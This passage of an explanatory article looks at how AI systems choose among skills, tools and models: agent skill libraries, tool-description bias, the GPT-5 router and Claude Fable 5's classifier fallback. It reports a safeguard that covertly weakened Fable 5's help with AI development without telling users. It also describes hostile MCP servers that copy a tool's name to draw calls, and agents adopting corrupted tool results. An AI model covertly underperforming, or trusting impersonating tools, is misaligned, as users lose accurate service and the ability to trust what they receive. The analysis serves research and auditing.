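Sending a request works well when only one car does it, but poorly when hundreds do it at once. A car's own sensors cannot detect whether many others are also sending requests, and testing one car at a time would not expose the problem. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles each car independently.

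By Waymo's account, this was mainly an arbitration error. Its cars crossed dark intersections successfully 7,000 times, so many of the waiting cars could probably have crossed too. That does not prove every waiting car could have, because cars may have asked for help mostly at the harder intersections.

During the blackout, Waymo overrode the cars' individual choices and instructed the fleet to pull over and park so that the cars could return to their depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). It also announced a software update to let them cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, but it leaves more decisions to the car's own perception, which failed in the Cruise crash.

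The Waymo outage does not refute Koopman's advice to wait after a collision. Collisions seldom happen to many cars at once, so they are unlikely to overwhelm the operators, and a car that gets no answer can stay where it is without dragging anyone. At a dark traffic light, a car that stays put while its request goes unanswered blocks the street, so the arbiter needs a different default there, such as parking at the curb after a set time.

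## Agent skill libraries: relevant skills that are never loaded

The Cruise car chose the wrong maneuver, but an arbiter can also fail by not selecting any skill. Language-model agents with a library of written skills commonly fail this way. As the library grows, they more often attempt tasks without opening the instructions that would have helped.

### How an agent chooses a skill

A skill of this kind is a folder with a file of instructions, often accompanied by scripts or reference material. The harness, which is the program that runs the model and gives it access to files and tools, at first puts only each skill's name and a short description into the prompt. The model opens the full file if it judges the skill relevant, so the description works as an initiation set written in prose. A user can also invoke a skill directly by typing its name, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with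 skills*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code. Agents choose software tools in much the same way, except that the harness usually supplies each tool's full definition from the start.

*Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes two ways of choosing skills. In implicit routing, the agent chooses skills while doing the task. In explicit routing, a separate step first chooses a few skills, and the agent sees only those.

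Their experiments use tasks from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to measure whether skills help. It has 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task comes with its files, one or more relevant skills, and a program that checks the result. In one task, the agent has to find the days on which certain water-level stations flooded. The task's three skills explain where to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds, and how to count the days.

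The task instructions never name the skills, so the agent has to find them. Access to the skills raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that finding the skills is usually not the bottleneck. But their agents saw only the skills written for the task and any built into the harness, whereas a real library may hold hundreds of others.

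### What happens as the library grows

Liu, Chen and Zhang added irrelevant skills to the library while keeping each task and the skills it needed the same. They used 82 of the tasks, leaving out five that did not run reliably, and sampled the irrelevant skills from more than 20,000 on an online skill market. Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) attempted every task three times in each condition. A task counts as solved if at least one of the three attempts passed. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the models chose skills but did not do the task.

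| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills opened | Runs that opened no skill | Tasks solved | Needed skills found when only choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% | 91.5% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% | 73.9% |

The agents seldom opened a wrong skill instead. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, only about 7% of runs opened a skill the task did not need, and about 4% opened a close substitute, such as "excel" when the task came with "xlsx". The average number of skills opened fell from 1.72 to 0.66.

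Much of this does not show up in the success rate. When the researchers added 100 irrelevant skills, GLM-5 opened 55.0% of the needed skills, down from 79.6%, but its success rate barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.1%. Over the whole range, the three models opened 63% fewer of the needed skills but solved only 25% fewer tasks.

One reason is that the models can solve some tasks without skills, 29.2% on average. Relevant skills raised that figure by 22.4 percentage points when the library contained nothing else, but by only 9.4 points when it also contained 1,000 irrelevant skills. The gain shrank by 58%, which is close to the fall in skills opened. An engineer who tracks only the success rate would need a baseline without skills to see how much of the gain was lost.

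Three proprietary models showed the same pattern on a subset of 37 tasks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of needed skills that the model opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. Claude still solved 62.2% of the tasks, down one task from 64.9%. Liu, Chen and Zhang treat these results as a consistency check because the sample is small.

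Newer models also tend to load no skill at all when they fail. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) tested models with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, each with only one relevant skill. Most of the drop in performance came between one skill and ten, especially for weaker models, and the results changed little after that. With the larger libraries, the models chose a wrong skill in at most a few percent of runs, and in almost all the other failures they chose none.

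### Separating the choice from the work

Implicit routing, unlike a behavior tree, has no separate arbiter. The same model chooses a skill, follows its instructions and does the rest of the task, often making several of these decisions in one response. If the log shows that the agent never opened a skill, the model may have overlooked it, rejected it as unnecessary, or planned to open it but not done so. Switching to a model that selects skills better would not show whether selection caused the failure, because the new model would also carry out the skills differently.

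The routing-only test avoids this problem by giving the same model a different job. The model receives the same task and list of skills, but only has to name up to five skills that are most likely to be useful. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the list, GLM-5 named 82.5% of the needed skills, although it had opened only 20.9% when doing the task. Kimi K2.5 named 80.7% and opened 40.5%, and MiniMax M2.5 named 58.4% and opened 21.5%. The models could therefore identify most of the needed skills from their names and descriptions.

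The test also shows that a crowded list makes choosing harder even when the model has nothing else to do, since the average fell from 98.4% to 73.9%. We can estimate the additional effect of doing the task by dividing the number of needed skills the agents opened by the number they could identify. This ratio was about 75% with no irrelevant skills and about 37% with 1,000. The larger library seems to have reduced both the models' ability to recognize the right skills and their tendency to open those they recognized.

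The comparison is imperfect because opening a skill takes a step and adds text to the prompt, while naming one does neither. Even without irrelevant skills, the agents left about a quarter of the needed ones unopened, and some of these omissions may have been sensible. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that choosing the designated skill does not guarantee success and that a related skill can sometimes help instead.

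Forcing the agent to open the skills shows more directly whether the unopened ones would have helped. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 55.4% of SkillsBench tasks when instructed to load every relevant skill and 51.2% when it could decide for itself. With distracting skills added, its score when deciding for itself fell to 43.5%. Letting the model choose therefore lowered its score by about 4 points without the distracting skills and 12 with them. The arbiter's shortfall may be larger than these figures, since loading every skill is not necessarily the best choice.

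Forced loading did not help Kimi K2.5, which scored 38.5% with it and 38.9% without it. Kimi already opened skills more often than Claude did, so its remaining failures probably came more from trouble using the instructions than from trouble finding them. The routing-only test could not have shown this, because it stops before the model uses any skill.

### How irrelevant descriptions interfere

The larger library also makes the prompt longer, which might alone explain the failures. To test this on ten tasks, Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the names, descriptions and file locations of the 1,000 irrelevant skills with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. They left the text of the needed skills readable.

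| Text hidden for the irrelevant skills | Needed skills opened |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3% |
| Names | 43.7% |
| File locations | 47.5% |
| Names and locations | 51.7% |
| Descriptions | 63.3% |
| Everything | 63.9% |

Hiding the descriptions alone worked about as well as hiding everything, and brought the agents close to the 73.5% they achieved on these tasks with no extra skills. Prompt length is therefore not the main cause. Liu, Chen and Zhang attribute the failures to the meaning of the irrelevant descriptions, which look like plausible alternative actions.

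This is good evidence against length as the cause, but weaker evidence about meaning. With every other description hidden, only the needed skills still had one. The agent might have recovered because irrelevant text no longer distracted it, or because the needed skills stood out as the few with readable descriptions. The samples were also small, with 30 runs for each row except the last, which had 90.

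In a second experiment on the same ten tasks, all the text remained readable and the agents were told to consider skills before starting. They opened 44.6% of the needed skills, up from 18.6% without the reminder but well below the result with hidden descriptions. In their first response, they planned to use only 39.9% of the needed skills. When the same models were given nearly the same text and only had to choose skills, they named 70.6%.

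This is the clearest evidence that choosing skills and carrying out a task interfere with each other. Liu, Chen and Zhang suggest that during a task, each skill description works like an instruction to open the skill if a certain situation arises, and the agent has to keep track of all these instructions. When it only has to choose skills, it can match the descriptions against the task once. This interpretation is based on behavior, and nobody has checked it against the models' internal processing.

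Agents did not always open the skills they planned to use. On a task about adaptive cruise control, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills, for the controller, the vehicle's motion and the performance measures. It opened only the first, and the run failed. The model had recognized the right skills, so anyone who checked only its plan would have thought the arbiter was working.

Telling agents more firmly to use skills could also make them load skills they don't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but did not require its procedure. The models that were best at using relevant skills tended to be worse at ignoring the unneeded skills in these tasks. In other tests, models that did not follow a skill well completed less of the task than they did without skills, apparently because they committed to the prescribed method but did not carry it through.

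### Crowding or similarity?

Li had studied the choice of skills in isolation in January 2026. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lists of 5 to 200 artificial skills and asked them only to pick the right one for each task. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. Li fits the results with the curve

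accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, and γ sets how steeply accuracy falls. The "capacity threshold" κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and it came out at 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o.

Li's fitted curve shows accuracy falling gradually as the library grows. For GPT-4o-mini, it gives about 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50 and 45% at 100. Li nevertheless compares the decline to a phase transition, with stable accuracy up to a critical size and a sharp drop beyond it. A designer who waited until the library reached that size would already have lost half the accuracy.

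A second experiment suggests that similarity between skills affects accuracy more than the number of skills does. When every skill was distinct, both models were always right, even with 20 skills. Li then paired each skill with another that had a similar description but a different function, such as computing an average instead of a sum. In libraries of the same total size, replacing distinct skills with such pairs reduced accuracy by 18 to 30 percentage points.

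Similarity may explain most of the first curve. Li drew the skills at random from 200 templates, which came in 40 categories of five. If a model always finds the right category but guesses among the skills in it, its accuracy will be the number of different categories in the library divided by the number of skills. With all 200 templates, that is 40/200, or 20%.

| Skills in the library | Li's fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini | Guessing within the right category |
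|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 91% |
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The model did slightly better than this guesser at most sizes, but the two columns decline together. This shows that a library can produce this curve even if there is no limit on how many options a model can handle. Li also thinks the decline probably reflects a growing number of confusable pairs. The resemblance does not prove that GPT-4o-mini was guessing, because the templates in a category differed in how specific they were.

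This would help explain why the models in the later study coped with much larger libraries, finding 73.9% of the needed skills among 1,000 others that were mostly unrelated to the task. Those models were also newer and could name up to five skills, so the two figures are not directly comparable. When distractors resemble the task, a few may be enough to cause trouble. Liu, Ji and colleagues searched for distractors related to each task and kept the total at five, yet the share of Claude's runs that loaded every needed skill fell from 49% to 31%.

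Both studies found that other skills' descriptions interfere with the choice, but the typical errors differ. Li's models had to return one skill, so their errors were wrong choices. Agents at work can choose none, and that was their usual error. Similarity explains why a model might confuse two skills for adding numbers, but not why an agent that could identify a skill left it unopened. The competition between choosing and acting explains that better.

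A third account, published in May 2026, places the problem in the number of tools the model sees at once. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, score a shortlist by comparing it with a random one of the same length:

score = log₂(P_selected / P_random)

Each P is the chance that the shortlist contains at least one suitable tool, and each additional bit doubles the selector's P relative to chance. In the paper's example, an agent has 58 tools, four of which suit the task. A random shortlist of five contains a suitable tool 31% of the time, so a perfect selector scores log₂(1/0.31), or 1.7 bits. With 20 tools on the shortlist, the random P rises to 83% and the best possible score drops to 0.28 bits. With all 58, any selector's shortlist contains a suitable tool, so the score is zero.

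Repantis and colleagues conclude that showing every tool leaves almost no room to beat chance. This is true of the shortlist by definition, because listing every tool involves no selection. The score would also be zero with five tools or 5,000, so it cannot explain why agents open fewer skills as a library grows. It also doesn't measure how well the model then chooses from the list. Picking one of the 58 tools at random would succeed only 4/58, or 7%, of the time, so a good arbiter could do much better than chance.

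Their experimental evidence comes from a text-classification task, not from tests of agents with tools. In that task, a language model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50% when one search method supplied 100 documents instead of 10. This supports their advice to show the model less, but the masking experiment suggests that the content of the extra text matters more than its length.

### Choosing skills before starting

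A shorter list should help under all three accounts. Liu, Chen and Zhang compared three ways of choosing at most five skills to pass to the agent. In the first, a language model reads the whole list. The second uses embeddings, which represent texts as numbers so that a program can find the descriptions closest to the task. The third, a hybrid method, has a language model write several search queries, collects the closest matches for each, and has the model choose among them.

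These are the results with 1,000 irrelevant skills.

| Method | Tasks solved | Needed skills opened | Tokens per run | Median delay before starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit routing | 38.6% | 27.4% | 1,966,000 | None |
| Model reads the list | 51.6% | 62.0% | 547,000 | 19 seconds |
| Embedding search | 46.5% | 58.6% | 503,000 | Not reported |
| Hybrid | 52.8% | 67.1% | 554,000 | 41 seconds |

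The best two methods brought the success rate back to about what it was without irrelevant skills. They also used less than a third as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), because the agent no longer had to process the full list of skills at every step. With ten irrelevant skills, none of the methods beat implicit routing. With 10,000, reading the whole list was no longer feasible, and the hybrid method solved 50.4% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for embedding search.

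The main drawback is that the agent cannot open a skill that the first step left out, even if it later becomes clear that the skill is needed. When a model read the list of 1,000, the average number of needed skills available to the agent fell from 2.52 to 1.78. Three of the 82 tasks had six or seven relevant skills, so a limit of five was certain to exclude at least one.

On the other hand, explicit routing makes the fault easier to locate. When a model read the list, it selected 73.9% of the needed skills, and the agent then opened 62.0% of the needed skills. The model therefore missed about 26%, and the agent could see another 12% but did not open them. With the hybrid method, these losses were 18% and 15%. Implicit routing leaves no record from which to separate the two kinds of loss.

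Li tested a different kind of explicit routing, in which the model first picks a group of skills and then a skill within it. With at least 60 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. But some skills within a group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one counted as correct. Part of the improvement may therefore come from choices that wouldn't have mattered to a user.

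### Skills the model never saw

A model may also fail to open a skill because the harness did not list it properly. The blog post *Claude Code skills not triggering* (2025) describes a version of Claude Code that allowed 15,000 characters for all skill names and descriptions combined. That version left out skills beyond the limit without warning the user, and it instructed the model never to use an unlisted skill. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Skill descriptions are truncated in initial agent context*, the code editor shortens descriptions when a user has many skills, and drops the descriptions entirely if they still do not fit.

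Even a complete description may omit information the arbiter needs. *SkillRouter* (2026) tested search methods on a library of about 80,000 skills and found that accuracy fell by 37 to 44 percentage points when the methods could not use the skills' full instructions. Missing information may therefore limit how well any arbiter can choose from descriptions alone. If so, the remedy is to rewrite the descriptions or let the arbiter search the full text. Missing information cannot explain the gap in the routing-only test, however, because the model saw the same descriptions whether or not it was also doing the task. A description can also mislead by making a skill sound more useful than it is.

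Even a short, accurate list of skills doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, the web-development company Vercel gave a coding agent a skill containing the documentation it needed, but in 56% of cases the agent never invoked the skill. Han and colleagues found that the harness also makes a large difference. GLM-5.1 opened the relevant skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 71% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An engineer investigating an unopened skill should therefore start with the exact prompt the model received, then run the routing-only test on the list of skills in that prompt.

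## Tool descriptions that sway a language model's choice

An agent may choose a tool for a poor reason. Language models compare tools by reading text from their providers, who usually want as many calls as possible. A flattering description or a place at the top of the list can determine which tool the model picks, even if every tool works perfectly.

Most of the research concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting applications to tools from many independent providers. Each provider runs a server that offers one or more tools. The model receives a listing for each tool, but not the tool's code. The listing contains the names of the server and the tool, a description, and the parameters, which are the inputs the tool accepts. Because the provider writes this listing, it in effect writes the initiation set for its own skill.

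### The equal-tools test

To isolate the bias, researchers offer a model several tools that do the same job. With n such tools, an unbiased router picks each one about 1/n of the time, and the distance from that rate is the bias. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, calculate it as

bias = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − 1/n|

where pᵢ is the share of requests for which the model picks tool i. Suppose a model divides its requests among five weather tools in the proportions 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. These differ from 20% by 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 points, which add up to 80, so the bias is 0.40. To make the shares equal, 40% of the requests would have to go to a different tool. A router that always picked the same tool would score 0.80, the maximum for five tools.

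The test needs many trials. A router that picks at random is unbiased, but chance alone would give it an average score of about 0.17 after 20 requests and about 0.04 after 500.

Blankenstein and colleagues built ten groups of five interchangeable tools from an online marketplace and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool appeared once in each position. This let them apply the same formula to list positions.

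| Model | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Averaging the two scores gives between 0.25 and 0.38 for each model. These averages are more severe than they look, because a router that always picked the same tool would average only 0.40, since its position bias would be zero. A router that always picked the first tool on the list would also average 0.40. Most of the models also favored the same tools, so a second model would not provide an independent check on the first.

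Newer models have the same weakness. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini pairs of identical listings, and both models picked the first listing about 86% of the time. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. When two order-placing tools differed only in name, all five models picked the first in at least 92% of trials.

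The direction of position bias can depend on the setup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always picked the first tool in some of Li and colleagues' comparisons, but in Wang's exploratory trials it picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. An engineer therefore has to measure the bias with the prompts that the agent will receive.

### Which differences change the choice

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with certain edited descriptions more than ten times as often as tools with the original descriptions. They also compared the edits with one another across 17 models and found that the effects varied.

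Wang tested praise that makes no checkable claim, such as "world-class". Adding four kinds of praise to one of two listings raised how often GPT-5.4-nano chose it from 53% to 96%, and how often GPT-5.4-mini did from 47% to 90%. A precise, verifiable specification helped no more than a single superlative. Wang also set aside three other areas of use until the analysis was settled. In those, the combined praise added 35 percentage points for nano and 31 for mini.

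Parameters can also affect which tool a model picks, although their main purpose is to tell the model how to call the tool. Li and colleagues offered models two email tools that differed only in the name of the field for the recipient's address. When the field was named "to" in one tool and "recipient_id" in the other, the models picked the second tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. When "receiver" replaced "recipient_id", they picked it in 35% to 51%. The name "recipient_id" may have suggested an account number rather than an email address. Giving both fields the same written explanation removed the effect.

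Across five tasks, Li and colleagues found that changing a tool's parameters had larger and more consistent effects than changing its name or description. Blankenstein and colleagues had found that parameters mattered least. The two results are compatible because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled only the text explaining the parameters, whereas Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure.

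Some of the bias may come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification tool. The model went from choosing that tool for 0.6% of requests to choosing it for 12.8%. The tool's listing had not changed, so reading the listings would not reveal this kind of preference.

### When a bias becomes an arbitration error

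A biased choice between equal tools is not an error under the substitution test, because each tool has the same chance of success and the arbiter's shortfall is therefore zero. The bias may still be unfair to providers or send most requests to an expensive tool, but it affects the task only when the tools differ in their chance of success.

Wang created such differences by giving one tool a limit too low for the request. For example, the user wanted to email 120 people, and one tool could send to only three recipients while the other could send to 500. Across four such tasks, GPT-5.4-nano picked the inadequate tool in 16% of trials when neither listing contained praise and in 51% when the inadequate tool's listing did. If the inadequate tool always fails and the other always works, praise increased the arbiter's shortfall from 0.16 to 0.51.

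The error depended on how hard the limits were to compare. With a 300 MB file and tool limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, nano picked the inadequate tool in 80% of trials with praise and 50% without. But neither model picked a tool that did not cover the right region or language, however much praise its listing contained.

A parameter name can cause the same kind of error. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the user wanted to copy someone in on an email, and only one of the two tools had a field for this. All five models picked that tool every time. When one of its parameters was named "recipient_id", three of the models picked it in only 53% to 67% of trials, although the other tool still could not copy anyone in.

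### Hostile providers

A hostile provider can exploit the same weakness to attract calls meant for another provider. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, connected five models to a legitimate server and a hostile one, and tried twelve versions of the hostile tool's listing. In five versions, no model called the hostile tool, so its presence alone was not enough to attract calls. The table combines the two most harmful versions, with 100 trials per model.

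| Model | Called the hostile tool | Asked for clarification | Called the legitimate tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16% | 84% | 0% |

Four of these models protected users less well than a random choice between the two tools would have. Half of the requests explicitly stressed the intended provider or the trusted destination, but this did not prevent the failures.

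Whether the arbiter is at fault depends on what it could observe. The protocol does not require a tool's listing to include a verified provider identity, so a model may have no reliable way to tell whose tool it is calling. Asking the user is then the best choice, and calling the hostile tool is an arbitration error. But frequent questions take up the user's time, and the user may not know the answer. Anbiaee and colleagues argue that the lasting fix is to tie each tool to a verified provider, which would change the information the arbiter receives.

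A model may also fail to notice a bad choice after it has called the tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the results that tools returned to 14 models. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each type of tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning or even stated the correct answer.

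### Defenses and their costs

Shuffling the list takes almost no effort and stops any provider from benefiting from a fixed position, but it does not improve the model's choice. If a model always picks the first of two tools and only one of them works, it will pick the broken one half the time when the list is shuffled.

Blankenstein and colleagues use a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to list every tool that could handle the request, and a program then picks one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced tool bias from 0.34 to 0.11 and position bias from 0.42 to 0.08.

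The filter requires an extra model call and leaves out some suitable tools. In a test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools that Qwen3-14B listed were suitable, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones. When only two tools were suitable, it missed 23%. As with preselection from a large skill library, the agent cannot use a tool that the filter has left out.

Random choice also loses the advantage of having a better tool. If two tools pass the filter and succeed 90% and 60% of the time, choosing at random succeeds 75% of the time, while a good arbiter would reach 90%. If one malicious tool and four legitimate ones pass the filter, the malicious tool still receives a fifth of the calls. The method therefore suits tools already shown to be trustworthy and about equally good.

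Normalizing the descriptions addresses the problem earlier. Wang replaced prose with structured fields for capabilities and limits. In the trials with inadequate limits, nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time when the other tool's prose description contained praise. The rate rose to 75% when the listing had both fields and praise, and to 88% with fields alone. Nano already chose correctly 84% of the time with prose that contained no praise, so the fields helped mainly by reducing the effect of praise. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 89% to 100%, but only when the praise was removed.

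Providers have little reason to remove praise from their own tool descriptions. In Wang's model of a registry (a public directory of tools) with two tools, each provider gains by adding praise whatever the other does. But if both add it, their shares are equal again and both are worse off than if neither had. A rule against praise that applies to every listing avoids this.

Labels and warnings were less reliable in Wang's exploratory trials with five models. A "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points for four models, but by only 3 for DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the prompt that some tools were commercial partners clearly affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points.

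A vetted registry could check both the provider's identity and the listing's contents. Wang recommends that registries control the fields, but points out that they would also have to verify them, which the experiments did not test. Verification could take a lot of work, since *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,449 of 10,831 MCP servers gave parameters the wrong meaning. Honest providers would have some incentive to cooperate, because a server whose descriptions met the study's quality standard received 72% of the choices among equivalent servers, when an even share would have been 20%.

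Permission limits restrict what a tool can do once the model has chosen it. A weather tool with no access to email cannot read the user's messages, however persuasive its description. But limits do not correct a bad choice of tool, and they cannot stop a tool from returning a false forecast. Limits that are too strict may also block legitimate work, an effect that none of these experiments measured.

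### Testing the choice as well as the tools

A model's choice among tools can be compromised even when every tool passes its own security test. An email tool that accepts up to three recipients may be safe and work as described, and the failure appears only when a model picks it to write to 120 people. A hostile tool might also pass if it behaves properly during the test.

The provider is at fault if a listing makes a false claim, and the arbiter may have chosen sensibly from the text it had. When a listing is accurate but full of praise, the arbiter is at fault if it gives the praise more weight than a stated limit.

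An auditor can test the arbiter by swapping the tools' descriptions and leaving the tools themselves unchanged. When Blankenstein and colleagues swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools, the two tools' shares of selections reversed in one group but barely changed in another. The descriptions were driving the choice in the first group, but the cause in the second was probably something else, such as the names, the parameters or a preference from training.

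The auditor first has to find tools that are equivalent. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2026) notes that marketplaces usually sort whole servers into broad categories, so the categories do not show which individual tools are comparable. Tools with the same name may not be equivalent either. Li and colleagues found 169 tools called "send_email" with 78 different sets of parameters.

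The log should list every tool in the order the model saw them and identify the server that received the call. Anbiaee and colleagues recorded the server because a hostile tool and a legitimate one can display the same name. GPT-5.4 called the hostile tool in all 50 trials of one condition, so checking that the model chooses consistently is not enough.

Tests with single requests can also miss biases that develop during a conversation. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* reports that models tend to reuse a tool they chose earlier, sometimes even when it is wrong for the new request. To detect this, an auditor can make the same request in conversations with different earlier tool calls.

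## ChatGPT and Claude: products that switch between models

A chat product may send requests to several models while showing users only the product's name. Each model is then a skill, and the arbiter is the software that decides which model receives a request. When that software breaks or changes, the answers can get worse while the product's name stays the same, and users tend to blame the model. This happened with OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2025 and with Anthropic's Claude in July 2026.

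### GPT-5's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, as a system of two main models. A fast model answered most questions, and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, took the harder ones. In ChatGPT, a router chose between them. Users had previously picked a model themselves from a menu that included GPT-4o and o3.

According to OpenAI's announcement, the router considered the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer required tools, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". OpenAI planned to keep training the router on users' manual switches between models, their preferences between answers, and measured correctness. ChatGPT also switched users to smaller versions of the models once they reached a usage limit, regardless of the question.

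The first of those training signals may provide the least data from the users the router serves worst, because people who don't know that the fast model answered have little reason to switch to the other one.

The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had been out of service for part of launch day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. In OpenAI's own tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-5 solved 74.9% with reasoning and 52.8% without it. Sending all of a programmer's requests to the fast model instead of the reasoning model could therefore have lowered the success rate by about 22 percentage points without any change to either model, a loss that counts as an arbitration error under the substitution test.

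The outage cannot explain every complaint. OpenAI had removed the older models on the same day, and many users missed GPT-4o's warmer style. Repairing the router would not have helped these users, so OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users could not easily tell which bad answers came from the outage, because ChatGPT did not clearly show which model had written each answer.

Altman promised to adjust when the router switched to reasoning, to show more clearly which model was answering, and to make reasoning easier to turn on manually. Within a week, ChatGPT's menu offered "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Altman also reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

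In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their questions now went to the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves. Wired reported that reasoning models cost much more to run and that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. Many people apparently preferred a quick answer to a better but slower one.

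Whether the router had been making arbitration errors therefore depends on what counts as success. Sending a hard question to the reasoning model may make a correct answer more likely, but it may also make the user less likely to wait for it. Removing the router left the choice of model to users. Few free users had chosen reasoning before the router began choosing it for them, partly because they had little access to it.

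### How Claude Fable 5 hands over requests

GPT-5's router was meant to choose the most suitable model, while the arbiter in Claude Fable 5 was built to keep potentially dangerous requests from reaching the strongest model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards and is open only to vetted partners. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, can answer instead. Anthropic argues that users are much better off with an answer from Opus than with a refusal.

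This is model fallback, and it works like a restriction on Fable 5's initiation set, based on what the model should be allowed to do rather than what it can do well.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the models, explains that the handover depends on how the customer reaches Fable 5.

| Access | What happens to a flagged request | How the customer finds out |
|---|---|---|
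| Claude's web, desktop and phone apps | The latest Opus model answers | A notice naming the model |
| Programming interface, by default | The request is blocked | A refusal with a category |
| Programming interface, with fallback turned on | A designated model answers | A field in the response |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the customer cannot turn this off | An event in the session record |

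The same flag can therefore give a user of the app a slightly weaker answer but cause the task to fail for a developer who has not turned on fallback.

According to Anthropic's early figures, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But the rate varied greatly between fields, because Fable 5 initially handed over most requests about biology and chemistry. If one session in 50 concerned biology and the classifiers flagged all of them, those sessions would add only two percentage points to the overall rate, but a biologist would almost never get an answer from Fable 5. The 5% figure also includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is not a false-positive rate.

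At launch, one safeguard weakened Fable 5's help with building advanced AI instead of switching to another model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the safeguard did this without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and replaced the hidden limit with a visible refusal or handover.

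To detect the original version, an auditor would have needed a record of every change to the prompt or the model. A record of which model answered would not have been enough, because the answer did come from Fable 5. The original version would have looked to users exactly like a skill error.

### What the handover costs

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share their weights, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. Few other products allow such a controlled comparison, because here the skill stays the same and only the arbiter differs.

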